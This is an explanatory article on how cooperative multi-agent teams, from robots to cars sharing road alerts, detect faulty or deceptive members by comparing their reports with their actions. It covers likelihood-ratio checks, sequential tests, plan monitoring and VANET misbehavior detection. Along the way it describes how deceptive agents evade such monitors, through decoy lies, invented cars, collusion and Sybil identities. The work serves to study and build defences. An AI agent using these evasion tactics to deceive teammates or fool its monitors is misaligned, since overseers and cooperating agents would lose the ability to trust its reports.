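# Detecting faulty or deceptive teammates by comparing what they report with what they do

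## The test and what it assumes

In a cooperative multi-agent system, several agents (robots, vehicles or computer programs) work towards a shared goal. Each usually sees only part of the world, so they send each other reports. The team relies on these reports being true, which makes it vulnerable when a member has a broken sensor, a noisy radio link or a goal of its own. A teammate often cannot check a report by looking for itself, since the report was meant to make that unnecessary, but it can usually watch what the reporting agent does next. If the team shares a known rule for choosing actions, that next action gives information about what the agent saw, and a teammate can compare it with the report.

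### Observations, claims and actions

A common mathematical model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) use it to study compromised agents in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent receives an observation that depends on the state of the world and picks an action. The agents' joint action moves the world to its next state, and the team receives one common reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains the agents in this model by trial and error.

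An agent receives an observation o, sends a claim m stating what it saw, and then takes an action a. The cooperative policy π(a|o), which everyone on the team knows, gives the probability that a properly working team member takes action a after observing o. The checker, which may be a teammate or an outside monitor, sees m and a but never o.

An honest, working agent sends m = o and draws its action from π(·|o), so its action should look like a draw from π(·|m). The consistency check computes π(·|m) from the claim and measures how probable the observed action is under it. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) applies this check directly to agents that all run the same policy. The checker feeds the teammate's reported observation into its own copy of the policy and compares the output with the action the teammate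 took. Trust in each teammate starts at 1.0, rises after a match and falls after a mismatch. The size of each change depends on running counts of consistent and inconsistent actions. For those counts, an action is consistent if its estimated value lies within a set margin of the best one, so an honest agent is not penalized when two good actions are nearly tied.

When the policy is random, a low π(a|m) is poor evidence by itself. An agent that picks evenly among a hundred actions does something with probability 1% every time, and nothing is wrong with it. The checker needs a comparison, and the likelihood ratio supplies one:

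L = P(a | the claim is false) / P(a | the claim is true) = Σ w(o) π(a|o) / π(a|m)

The sum runs over every observation o other than the claimed one, and w(o) is the probability the checker assigns to o given that the claim is false. With two possible observations, the sum has a single term. By Bayes' rule, the checker's odds that the claim is false, after seeing the action, equal its prior odds times L, and ratios from independent occasions multiply. The numerator is correct only if an agent making a false claim still acts on what it saw, but a liar can also act as if its lie were true.

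### Reading an observation off an action

The same rule works when the agent makes no claim. An observer who knows the policy can weight its prior belief in each possible o by π(a|o) to get a posterior belief about what the agent saw. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who sees a truck ahead slow down before an intersection and infers that there is probably an obstacle. This inference depends on the driver knowing why trucks slow down.

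In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) measured how much information actions can convey in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own and may give only a limited number of hints. They trained agents that keep a "public belief", a probability distribution over the hidden cards based only on information common to all players, so that every player computes the same one. On each turn, a shared procedure selects a table that assigns an action to every possible private observation. The acting player makes the move listed for its own observation. The other players then rule out each private observation for which the table lists a different move and rescale the remaining probabilities. In two-player games, roughly 40% of the information about the hands came from conventions about what a move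 implies, and the rest came from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. In one convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases.

Hanabi's rules require hints to be true, so these agents had no false claims to catch. The result concerns how much an agent's actions reveal when its policy is known. The consistency check compares that information with what the agent claims.

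### A robot at a corridor

Suppose only one robot can see whether a corridor is clear or blocked. Under the cooperative policy, it advances with probability 0.9 if the corridor is clear and 0.05 if it is blocked. If it doesn't advance, it waits. The robot reports "blocked" and then advances.

The robot's advance had probability 0.05 if its claim is true and 0.9 if the claim is false, meaning it saw a clear corridor, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. If a checker initially gave the robot a 1% chance of sending false reports, the odds start at 1 to 99, and one such episode raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. That justifies continuing to watch the robot but hardly justifies removing it from the team. A second such episode, at another corridor, would raise the odds to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%, and a third would raise the probability to about 98%.

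Waiting counts as evidence that the robot's claim is true. A robot that reports "blocked" and waits produces a ratio of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so one such wait after two suspicious advances lowers the 77% to about 26%. Even a liar that makes no effort to hide waits at one clear corridor in ten under its policy. The natural logarithm of the ratio, averaged over this liar's actions, is about 2.4 per corridor. This average is the KL divergence between the liar's behaviour and that of a robot whose claim is true, and it determines how quickly the test detects the liar. Moving from a 1% prior to even odds takes a total of about 4.6, or roughly two corridors.

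The multiplication is valid only if the hypothesis describes a lasting condition of the robot ("it reports 'blocked' when it sees a clear corridor") and each episode is an independent observation. Three advances into the same corridor based on one decision count as little more than one observation. The result also depends on the prior. If the prior is 0.1% instead of 1%, three episodes raise the probability to about 85%.

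### A mismatch is not a motive

The word "deception" implies knowledge. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a work on agents that model each other's reasoning, defines a deceptive policy as one that "knowingly installs false belief" in another agent. The ratio of 18 doesn't measure knowledge, and several different kinds of robot would produce the same or a similar ratio.

One robot sees a clear corridor, sends "blocked" to keep its teammates away, and advances. A second sees a clear corridor, sends "clear", and advances, but interference on the radio link changes its message to "blocked". A third reports "blocked" because the camera that feeds its reports has failed, but it advances because the laser scanner that feeds its steering shows a clear corridor. The checker computes a ratio of 18 for all three. A fourth robot sees a real obstacle and reports it truthfully, but its drive has jammed and pushes it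 forward whatever the policy prescribes. An advance is then certain, so the ratio of "jammed drive" to "working robot with a true claim" is 1/0.05 = 20. The advance is therefore slightly more likely under a jammed drive than under a lie.

A fault is harder to detect when a single failed sensor feeds both the report and the steering. If the robot wrongly registers an obstacle, it reports "blocked" and waits, so the checker finds no mismatch. An agent that is sincerely wrong will pass because the check compares its claim only with what it acted on, not with the actual state of the corridor.

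Kazari and colleagues face the same ambiguity in a setting without reports. An attacker may corrupt a robot's observations or seize control of its actions, but the other agents see only what the robot does, so one detector has to cover both attacks. It can raise an alarm but does not help identify the cause, for which the team needs other evidence. If a second robot inspects the corridor and finds it clear, the claim was false; if it finds an obstacle, the claim was true and the action was wrong. An onboard log can show whether the message changed in transit. A liar's errors should also favour the liar, while errors from a faulty link probably would not consistently favour anyone, but it takes many reports to establish that pattern.

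Before any of this evidence arrives, assuming a fault rather than deception seems too optimistic, even in a cooperative team. *ℵ-IPOMDP* notes that accounts of cooperative games commonly assume that members have nothing to gain from lying. But Piazza and Behzadan built their defence against a self-interested agent with access to the team's channel, and they also mention agents that an attacker hijacks for a time. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points to earlier work in which reinforcement-learning objectives promoted deceptive signals even in cooperative games. The cause may not matter much when deciding whether to use the message, but it matters when deciding whether to repair the robot or exclude it.

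The check also covers only some kinds of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* counts hiding information and making misleading statements as deception, along with making false claims. A robot that sees an obstacle and doesn't report it has made no claim, so the check has nothing to put into π(·|m).

### What the checker needs

The checker must be able to interpret a teammate's message as an observation, because the test conditions a policy on that message. Trained teams often exchange strings of numbers whose meaning depends on the network that receives them, so Piazza and Behzadan have their agents transmit the observation itself. The team then gives up any compact code it might have learned, and noise in transmission can still make an honest agent look inconsistent.

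The checker has to see the action and identify it correctly. Hu and Foerster assume that teammates see each other's last action, which they consider common in board games and in some real settings such as driving. Errors in identifying the action quickly weaken the evidence. If a checker at the far end of the building mistakes an advance for a wait, or the reverse, one time in ten, the probability of an apparent advance is 0.82 at a clear corridor and 0.14 at a blocked one, so the ratio between them falls from 18 to about 6.

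The checker must also know the teammate's policy. In the Hanabi work, it does because the agents are trained together. Piazza and Behzadan assume either that the agents are identical or that teammates' policies are open to the rest of the team. In the model of Kazari and colleagues, an agent's action depends on its whole history of observations and actions, so a checker that uses only the latest claim may compute the wrong distribution. For example, a robot that waits before a corridor it has just called clear may be acting on something it saw a minute earlier.

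Finally, the policy has to act differently on different observations. Hu and Foerster examine what happens as this dependence weakens. They take an agent that always chooses its best action and make it act at random with probability ε, as many learning agents do to explore during training. This adds the same probability to an action under every observation, so the action reveals less about what the agent observed. Suppose a robot has two actions and, without the randomness, would always advance when the corridor is clear and always wait when it is blocked. At ε = 0, a single mismatch between its report and its action is proof. The likelihood ratio falls to 19 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 0.5, and at ε = 1 the action doesn't change the observer's belief.

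A team can have this problem without any exploration. If the policy advanced with probability 0.6 at a clear corridor and 0.4 at a blocked one, the ratio for a suspicious advance would be 1.5. A checker starting from 1% would then need about 57 corridors on average to reach even odds, compared with two in the original example. Kazari and colleagues found something similar in a simulated game where three agents hunt a prey. Early in each episode, their detector rated the five available moves as almost equally likely. Detection took a larger share of the episode than in a combat game where the detector could nearly rule out some actions.

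For this reason, the test cannot check some claims even with a sharp policy. A robot ordered to hold its position will wait whether the corridor is clear or blocked, so its actions cannot reveal a false report about the corridor, even though a teammate planning a route may depend entirely on that report.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an honest, working agent that the check flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of faulty or deceptive agents that it flags. Both depend on the checker's threshold. The crudest rule at the corridor flags any robot that reports "blocked" and advances. It flags the liar on 90% of its false reports and an honest robot on 5% of its true ones. Over 20 blocked corridors, however, the honest robot has a 64% chance of at least one flag. Interpreting an error rate therefore requires knowing what it counts. Kazari and colleagues count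 whole episodes, so their true positive rate is the fraction of attacked episodes in which the detector raises an alarm, and their false positive rate is the fraction of unattacked episodes in which it does so. They also report the time to detect, which is the average number of steps from the start of an attack to the alarm, or to the end of the episode if no alarm comes.

Waiting for more evidence improves both rates. Suppose the checker watches four corridors where the robot reports "blocked" and counts how often it advances. The robot sees a clear corridor each time if it is lying and a blocked one if it is honest.

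| Flag the robot after | Honest robots flagged | Liars flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more advances | 18.5% | 99.99% |
| 2 or more advances | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 or more advances | 0.05% | 94.8% |
| 4 advances | 0.0006% | 65.6% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one across all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest robot, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC is 0.925 for one corridor and about 0.999 for four.

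A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 robots are liars, and a team flags any robot after two advances in four. The rule catches practically all 10 liars but also flags about 14 of the 990 honest robots, so most flagged robots are honest. Raising the threshold to three advances still catches between nine and ten liars and flags, on average, only half an honest robot. The AUC is the same in both cases because it averages over thresholds, but a team has to choose one.

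A checker need not fix the number of corridors in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that multiplies likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops as soon as the product passes an upper or a lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for two fully specified hypotheses, no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. A checker that never formally clears a teammate can drop the lower limit. If it then raises the alarm only when the product exceeds 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α (*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, 2026). This bound holds regardless of when or why the monitoring stops, a point *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes about a different kind of monitoring.

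For α = 1% the limit is 100, and two advances in a row exceed it with a product of 324. The liar triggers the alarm within two corridors 81% of the time and within four about 96% of the time. An honest robot that faces an endless series of blocked corridors has about a 0.3% chance of ever triggering it. These figures assume that honest robots follow the policy exactly. If wear or poor calibration makes them advance at 10% of blocked corridors instead of 5%, their chance of a false alarm rises to about 1.3%, above the promised 1%, even though all their reports are true.

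## Teams with explicit plans and traffic rules, 1991 to 2008

The earliest checks of behaviour against a shared policy did not use probabilities. Designers wrote the policy by hand, as a team plan or a set of driving rules, so an action was either permitted or forbidden in a given situation. The checker tested whether the action would have been permitted in any situation consistent with its own view, rather than computing a likelihood ratio. It could learn only a limited amount this way, because the same action was often permitted in several situations and the checker usually saw only part of the situation.

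### Lies that the liar has to carry out

The first results came from research on bargaining between agents that serve different owners. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) analysed agents in a toy world of blocks and found that an agent can sometimes gain by lying when the others lack full information about it. Their work on shared tasks classifies these lies by what happens when the liar has to act on them.

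Two postmen can save walking by exchanging letters. Each declares which letters he has, and they then bargain as if the declarations were true. The two researchers also use this procedure in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. One postman declares a letter he doesn't have, hoping the extra work will win him a better deal. If the letter is a phantom, the lie is discovered as soon as the agreement assigns that delivery to the other postman, because the liar has nothing to hand over. If it is a decoy, the liar can write a letter to that address when he has to produce one.

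Decoys are hard to rule out. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, show that decoys often benefit the liar in "subadditive" domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, even if the liar lacks full information about the other agent's goals. In the narrower class of "concave" domains, adding a job to a long list never adds more work than adding it to part of that list. No lie benefits the liar there, provided the agents bargain only over deals in which a lottery picks one of them to do all the work. Elsewhere, a decoy is a simple form of imitation, because the liar can make his actions match his claim by buying a stamp and perhaps walking farther.

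In *Using Trust for Detecting Deceitful Agents in Artificial Societies*, Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000) have agents announce how they will play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An observer estimates an agent's honesty as the share of rounds observed so far in which its move matched its announcement. Because the announcement concerns the agent's own next move, the observer can check it without knowing the agent's policy.

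### Inferring a teammate's place in the plan

Kaminka and Tambe began with teams that failed even though no agent lied. They had helped to build software pilots for a simulated battlefield called ModSAF and players for RoboCup, a simulated football competition. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000) describes dozens of failures that the agents never noticed, though people watching the screen usually spotted them quickly. Each agent assumed that its teammates were coordinating with it because it had received no message to the contrary. In a preliminary count, more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in relationships between agents, such as a disagreement about which plan the team was executing.

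Constant status reports by radio would not have solved this, because the helicopters flew in hostile territory, the reports would have taken up too much of the channel, and in some cases the radio had failed. Instead, an agent inferred its teammates' state from their movements and compared the agents with one another, which Kaminka and Tambe call socially attentive monitoring. This comparison doesn't require information about whether the mission is on course. If two members of a convoy drive off in different directions, the monitor can detect the difference without being given the right heading.

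The cooperative policy in these teams is a tree of plans. "Execute mission" is at the top, with plans such as "fly the flight plan" and "wait at the waypoint" below it, and more specific manoeuvres below those. Each plan has conditions for starting and ending it. The designer marks some plans as team plans, which all members must execute together. An algorithm called RESL sets up a copy of the tree for each teammate and tags every branch that fits the teammate's visible behaviour.

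In one mission, a scout and two attackers were to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land and wait while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. A sensor failure kept one attacker from detecting the waypoint, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed.

Suppose the failing attacker is monitoring its landed teammate. It compares its own plan with its teammate's, starting at the top of the tree. Both helicopters are executing the mission, so they agree at the first level. At the second level, the failing attacker is still following the flight plan while its teammate is waiting at the waypoint. These are both team plans, so the monitor reports a failure of teamwork.

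The failing attacker can also work out what the disagreement is about. Presumably, an agent that continues with a plan believes that none of the conditions for ending it holds, and an agent that has just started a plan believes that the condition for starting it holds. The flight plan ends when a pilot sees the enemy, detects the waypoint or receives an order to halt, so the failing attacker believes that none of these has happened. The waiting plan starts when a pilot detects the waypoint, so the two sets of beliefs contradict each other only on whether the waypoint has been detected. The failing attacker can adopt its teammate's belief and land, or ask the teammate about it.

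In this example, the monitor tests the implicit claim that each team member is executing the team's current plan, though no helicopter has sent a claim. The contradiction also does not show which helicopter is wrong. If the landed attacker had registered a waypoint that wasn't there, it and the scout would disagree in the same way. Watching the scout would not resolve this, because the scout flies on in either case.

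### Behaviour that fits more than one plan

As the scout's flight shows, the same behavior can fit more than one plan. A scout flying low could be following the flight plan or could have gone ahead from the waypoint. A landed attacker could be waiting for the scout or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. With two possible plans for each of the three helicopters, an outside observer has eight combinations to consider even when everything is going well. All three helicopters agree in only one of them.

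Kaminka and Tambe rank the combinations by "coherence", the number of agents divided by the number of different plans they are executing. Three helicopters on one plan have a coherence of 3, a two-to-one split has 3/2, and three different plans have 1. The monitor picks the most coherent combination that fits its observations and raises an alarm only if that combination still contains a disagreement.

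The coherence rule is sound, meaning that every alarm reflects a real disagreement. If all agents are executing the same plan, and the monitor never drops an agent's true plan from its list of candidates, then that plan is a candidate for every agent. Full agreement is therefore one of the available combinations, so the monitor chooses it or an equally coherent one and raises no alarm. The rule is not complete, meaning that it can miss real disagreements. The opposite rule, which picks the least coherent combination, is complete but not sound.

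In *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe (1999) worked through all eight ways the three helicopters could detect or miss the waypoint. The team disagrees in six cases. In the other two, all three detect it or all three miss it.

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements detected, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker, most coherent combination | 4 | 0 |
| An attacker, least coherent combination | 6 | 2 |
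| The scout, most coherent combination | 6 | 0 |

The attacker misses only the two cases in which both attackers are on one plan and the scout is on the other. The scout flies under both plans, so the likelihood ratio between the plans is 1 and the attackers cannot tell from its behaviour which one it is following.

The lone attacker sees the same thing whether or not the scout agrees with it, so any fixed rule for picking one combination will give the same answer in both situations and be wrong in one. The attacker can instead apply both rules and treat a disagreement as certain only when both indicate one. This settles four of the eight cases here and leaves the other four for a radio query.

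The scout does better because it knows its own plan and can see the attackers, which fly under one plan and land under the other. Kaminka and Tambe prove that when all team members monitor each other using the coherence rule, their monitoring is sound and complete if, for every pair of team plans, at least one member's behavior under one plan cannot be mistaken for its behavior under the other. They later call such a member a key agent for that pair. Designers can often meet this condition because team members usually have different roles.

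Completeness here means that at least one member notices the disagreement, and the rest of the team benefits only if that member reports it. When both attackers miss the waypoint, only the scout can tell. A faulty scout with a working monitor would still report it, but a deceptive scout that wanted the attackers to fly on could say nothing. The theorem was meant for teams whose members want to agree, and it doesn't cover a deceptive scout.

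It also guarantees only that the teammates agree, not that they are right. If all three helicopters miss the waypoint, they fly on together and no alarm sounds. If the scout never finds the enemy, the attackers wait on the ground indefinitely, and all three still agree. An alarm can also correctly signal a disagreement but misidentify its cause. In another set of cases, the scout's message calling the attackers forward was lost, and they stayed on the ground. The scout detected the disagreement but attributed it to an order to halt, because a waiting helicopter looks the same as one obeying such an order.

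### Watching thousands of agents

If each agent has two possible plans, the number of combinations of plans doubles with each additional agent. Kaminka and Bowling (2002), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, avoid this growth with an algorithm called YOYO, which represents only combinations in which the team agrees. It detects a disagreement when no such combination fits the observations.

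YOYO keeps one plan tree for the whole team and a second tree that records the subteams and the plans each subteam's members should execute together. Suppose the referee has stopped a football match, so the players should be standing in position, but a defender sees a forward running towards the goal. YOYO marks the plan "interrupt" as matching the defender's own state and "play" as not matching it, and does the reverse for the forward's run. Neither plan matches both players, so there is no plan the whole team could be executing, and YOYO reports a disagreement. It does not report one when forwards attack and defenders defend during play, because the second tree assigns those plans to different subteams.

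YOYO's running time grows linearly with the number of agents and, in the worst case, with the square of the size of the plan tree. On randomly generated monitoring problems with 3,000 agents, YOYO took less than half a second on average, while the older method took 400 to 650 seconds in the three test domains where behaviour was ambiguous. The older method was evidently far from its theoretical worst case, since no computer could work through 2^3,000 combinations.

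YOYO's faster method detects only that a disagreement exists, not which agents are involved or how far it extends. Finding a faulty teammate requires knowing which agents disagree, so the monitor has to go back and reconstruct the individual hypotheses that YOYO left out.

In a large team, no agent can see all the others, but the earlier guarantee required every agent to watch all key agents. Kaminka and Bowling prove that a weaker requirement is enough. For each pair of plans that includes its current one, an agent that isn't a key agent for the pair needs to watch only one agent that is. The key agents for each pair must still all watch one another.

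This requirement is still hard to meet in football. Every player stands still during an interruption and runs during play, so all eleven are key agents, but a player typically sees only two or three teammates. Kaminka and Bowling reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of game situations and found that the requirement held without communication in about 5% of them. They suspected, but had no proof, that it would be enough for each key agent to watch, or be watched by, one other key agent. That weaker requirement would hold in more than 70% of the situations.

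As stated, that condition is too weak. Four players could form two pairs, with each player watching only its partner. If one pair plays on while the other stands still, each player sees its partner following the same plan, so nobody notices the split. The links between players have to connect the whole team. With two plans and only key agents, a connected team is enough, because any chain of links between players on different plans must include a link that directly joins a player on one plan to a player on the other.

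### Driving rules as a machine with four states

Cars on a highway have their own destinations and speeds rather than a team plan, and they cooperate only by following rules that prevent collisions. A monitor therefore has to determine whether a car's manoeuvre was right for the traffic around it, even when some of that traffic is out of view. *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems* (Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues, 2007) presents a monitor that uses only a car's own sensors and the shared rules to look for cars that break those rules, whether because of a fault, tampering or malice.

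They write the rules as an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain conditions hold. The states are the four permitted manoeuvres: drive fast, move left, move right and slow down. A lane counts as free if it has no car within a set distance. The transitions for a two-lane highway are as follows.

| Current manoeuvre | Condition | Next manoeuvre |
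|---|---|---|
| Fast | A car is close ahead and the left lane is free | Left |
| Fast | A car is close ahead and the left lane is occupied or doesn't exist | Slow |
| Fast | The car is in the left lane and the right lane is free | Right |
| Left or right | The car has reached the new lane | Fast |
| Slow | No car is close ahead | Fast |
| Slow | A car is close ahead and the left lane becomes free | Left |

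A monitor that saw all the relevant traffic could run this automaton and check that the driver made the prescribed move. The difficulty is that another vehicle or the limits of its sensors may hide part of the road. Fagiolini and colleagues treat the traffic on the hidden road as an unknown input to the automaton. The monitor then works backwards, looking for a value of that input that would explain what the car did:

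1. It counts the cars it can see near the car under observation and assumes, for the moment, that there are no others.
2. It divides each condition in the rules into a part that it can evaluate and a part that depends on the hidden road.
3. It predicts every permitted manoeuvre. Where the hidden part decides whether the driver should change manoeuvre, the prediction includes both changing and continuing.
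4. It simulates each predicted manoeuvre with the car's equations of motion. If one of the resulting paths matches the observed path, it classifies the car as correct.
5. If none matches, it adds one hypothetical car to the hidden road and predicts again. It continues until the behaviour has an explanation or no more cars would physically fit. In the second case, it declares the observed car faulty.

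With a full view of the road, step 3 yields a single manoeuvre and the method reduces to running the original automaton.

### An unseen car as an excuse

In the simulated example, the monitor approaches another car, car 1, from behind. The monitor sees no other traffic, but the part of the road near car 1 that it can't see has room for one more vehicle.

| Behaviour of car 1 | Permitted with no hidden car | Permitted with one hidden car | Verdict |
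|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast in the right lane | Fast | Not needed | Correct |
| Moves left | Fast | Fast or left | Correct |
| Drives fast in the left lane with the right lane free | Right | Right | Faulty |

Car 1's move to the left would make no sense on an empty road, but the rules prescribe it if a slower car is ahead, so the monitor infers that such a car may exist and accepts the move. Once car 1 is in the left lane, the monitor detects that the right lane beside it is free. The rules now require car 1 to return, and because no vehicle on the still-hidden part of the road would change that, the monitor cannot reconcile staying in the left lane with the rules.

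The monitor would reach the same verdict on the lane change whether or not there was a slower car. A driver that pulls out for no reason passes the check whenever the monitor cannot see the road ahead of that driver. In this run, the monitor's later observations provide some evidence that there was no slower car. If car 1 had just pulled out to pass one, that vehicle would probably still be nearby in the right lane, but the monitor now sees that the lane is free. The monitor resets its count of hypothetical cars to zero for the new manoeuvre and never compares the two findings.

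The monitor of Fagiolini and colleagues accepts any possible excuse, however unlikely, so it never flags an honest driver as long as its rules and sensors are exact. A checker using likelihood ratios would weigh each excuse by its probability. Suppose a slow car is ahead on 10% of hidden stretches. An honest driver then pulls out on 10% of them, and a driver whose fault is to always pull out does so on every one, so each move to the left has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the checker starts with a 1% probability that the driver is faulty, three such moves on separate stretches raise it to about 91%, whereas the monitor would accept all three.

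The weighted version can flag honest drivers if its estimate of traffic density is wrong. If slow cars are ahead on 30% of stretches, the correct ratio is about 3.3, and suspicion after the same three moves should be only 27%. A monitor that considers only what is possible needs no such estimate, which is an advantage for a system that might brake or swerve in response to an alarm.

The highway example is a single simulated run with exact measurements. It demonstrates the logic but gives no error rates. Its formal rules also have no time limits, such as a deadline for returning to a free right lane, so a monitor on a real road would need some tolerance for reaction time.

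### Pooling observations when monitors may lie

Cars that share their observations can see more of the road, which leaves fewer hidden stretches that could excuse a violation. The Pisa group had already shown that cars can detect a violator this way, as long as they all report truthfully. *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots* (Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2008) drops that assumption. Each car regularly broadcasts its own position and those of all the cars it can see, and each receiver combines these reports with its own observations. If the monitor can explain a car's behaviour only by assuming something on the hidden road, it now classifies the car as "uncertain" instead of "correct".

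When cars share reports, a violator can report a made-up car that would excuse its behaviour, instead of relying on the monitor to suppose that one exists. In the simulated example, car a3 stays in the left lane although the right lane is free, and none of its four neighbours can prove the violation with its own sensors. Car a3 then reports a sixth car, a6, ahead of it, where the following car a2 cannot see. If a2 believed the report, it would judge a3 to be cooperative.

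The system tests a reported position before using it. If the receiver can see the car, it relies on its own sensors and ignores the report. Otherwise, the position must be physically possible. A known car must have been able to get there from its last accepted position in the time available, and a new car must first appear just beyond the receiver's radio range. To tolerate up to m lying cars, the receiver also requires compatible reports from m + 1 cars before it accepts a position.

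In the example, m is 1, so each position needs two reports. Car a2 sees a1 and a3 directly. It accepts a4's position after reports from a1 and then a4, and a5's position after reports from a4 and later a5. Only a3 reports the invented car, a6, so a2 leaves a6 out when it assesses a3's driving. The published log lists the positions that a2 accepted and those it left uncertain, but not a final verdict on a3.

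The threshold protects against both invented and omitted cars if every real car is in view of at least m + 1 honest ones, counting the car itself. Receivers never accept an invented car, because it can have at most m supporters. A real car always has at least m + 1, so liars cannot hide it by leaving it out of their reports. Such an omission could otherwise frame an honest driver, since a car that pulls out to pass a slow vehicle looks like a violator if nobody else reports the slow vehicle. Bicchi and colleagues also assume that honest cars form a majority around any given car, that messages arrive reliably and that receivers can tell who sent them.

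For this to work, the radio's range must cover the distance within which a car needs to monitor others for its own safety, plus the distance over which traffic can influence those cars. For example, at a top speed of 30 metres per second and with 5 seconds to react, the safety distance is 150 metres. If cars respond to traffic up to 100 metres away, the radio needs a range of at least 250 metres. A tolerance of 3 metres in reported positions would require a broadcast every tenth of a second.

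The requirement for honest witnesses is harder to meet in light traffic. A real a6 with a working radio could confirm its own position and would need only one other witness. An old car without a radio, visible only to a3, would fail the test as the invented car did, even if a3 reported it truthfully. Raising m makes the requirement even harder to meet because every real car needs more witnesses, but lowering m makes collusion easier. With m set to 1, a3 needs only one accomplice in a suitable position to make the others accept a6.

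## False road alerts and the driver's next move, 2009 to 2011

When a car warns of a crash or a road block, the drivers behind it cannot yet see that stretch of road. How people then drive past the spot is evidence for or against the warning. The schemes in this section use that evidence to test messages, whereas the highway monitor checked only whether a manoeuvre was legal.

Cars exchange these warnings by short-range radio in a vehicular ad hoc network (VANET). Each message carries a digital signature and a certificate from a trusted authority, which together prove that the message came from the holder of a registered key and that nobody altered it. Van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* that this excludes only attackers who have no key. A registered car can still sign a false alert,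 and a car with a broken sensor signs its wrong readings. Ghosh, Varghese and colleagues (2009) therefore treat the truth of a message as a separate problem from its authentication in *Misbehavior detection scheme with integrated root cause detection in VANET*. The authority can withdraw a liar's certificate only after somebody detects the lie.

### The explanation with the fewest liars

An early approach compared reports from many cars. In *Detecting and correcting malicious data in VANETs*, Golle, Greene and Staddon (2004) have each car search for the best explanation of all the data it has received, allowing that some senders may be lying. A patent application, *Method and apparatus for detecting and correcting malicious data* (Golle, Greene and colleagues, 2006), describes the procedure in detail.

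Each car keeps a model of what is possible on the road. For example, two cars cannot occupy the same place, and a car within another's sensor range should be detected where it claims to be. When reports conflict, the receiving car labels each one as truthful, malicious or a "spoof", meaning its supposed sender doesn't exist. The reports labelled truthful must fit the model, and they always include the car's own observations. Several labellings usually meet this requirement, so the car ranks them, typically preferring the one with the fewest malicious cars. If the best labellings are nearly tied, the car can choose to accept only the reports that all of them label truthful.

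Suppose a car claims to be in the left lane and three neighbours place it in the right lane. Either the first car is lying or all three neighbours are. If each car lies independently with probability 1%, the first explanation is about 9,800 times as probable. That ratio depends heavily on independence, and three cars working together could frame the fourth. Golle and colleagues argue that such groups have trouble staying in formation in moving traffic, but acknowledge that an attacker who knows how explanations are ranked can design a lie that makes the highest-ranked one wrong.

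Counting liars also requires knowing how many cars there are. In a Sybil attack, a single car sends messages under many names and can outvote the honest cars around it. Golle and colleagues counter this by using sensors to tie each message to a physical source. For example, a camera can see the light beam that carries the message. Cars then vouch that others farther away are real, separate cars.

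The method assumes dense traffic and almost instant sharing of reports, and van der Heijden and colleagues note that nobody evaluated whether its detection step was feasible. The method also needs several cars to observe the same event, but the first car to come round a bend and find a crash may be the only witness.

### Predicting how a driver reacts to a crash

*Detecting misbehaviors in VANET with integrated root-cause analysis* (Ghosh, Varghese and colleagues, 2010) uses drivers' movements to check post-crash notifications, in which a crashed car broadcasts its position so that others can avoid it. A driver approaching the reported site can usually see whether there is a crash and steers accordingly, so the driver's path indicates what the driver saw.

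Velukar, Vispute and colleagues (2012), in *Recognition of Misbehaviors in VANET with Incorporated Root-Cause Analysis*, give a step-by-step account of the method. The car's computer records its lane at regular intervals. From past driving it estimates a matrix P, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a driver in lane i will be in lane j one interval later. A second matrix, T, describes driving at the crash site. If the crash is in lane 1 of a two-lane road, for example, a driver in lane 1 always moves to lane 2. On the approach, the driver follows a mixture of the two:

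M = (1 − α)P + αT

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and increases as the car gets closer to the crash. The computer generates a large number of paths from M and averages their lane numbers at each interval to get the path it expects if the crash is real. The matrix P supplies the expected path in ordinary traffic. The deviation between an expected path x̂ and the actual path x is the sum of squared differences in lane number:

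d = Σ (xₜ − x̂ₜ)²

The computer makes these comparisons before and after the reported crash site. It uses one threshold for closeness to the crash path and another for closeness to the ordinary path. The combined results indicate which part of the alert is wrong, or what Ghosh and colleagues call its root cause.

| Path before the reported site | Further comparison | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the crash path | Close to the ordinary path after the site | True alert, correct position |
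| Close to the crash path | Far from the ordinary path after the site | Real crash, farther on than reported |
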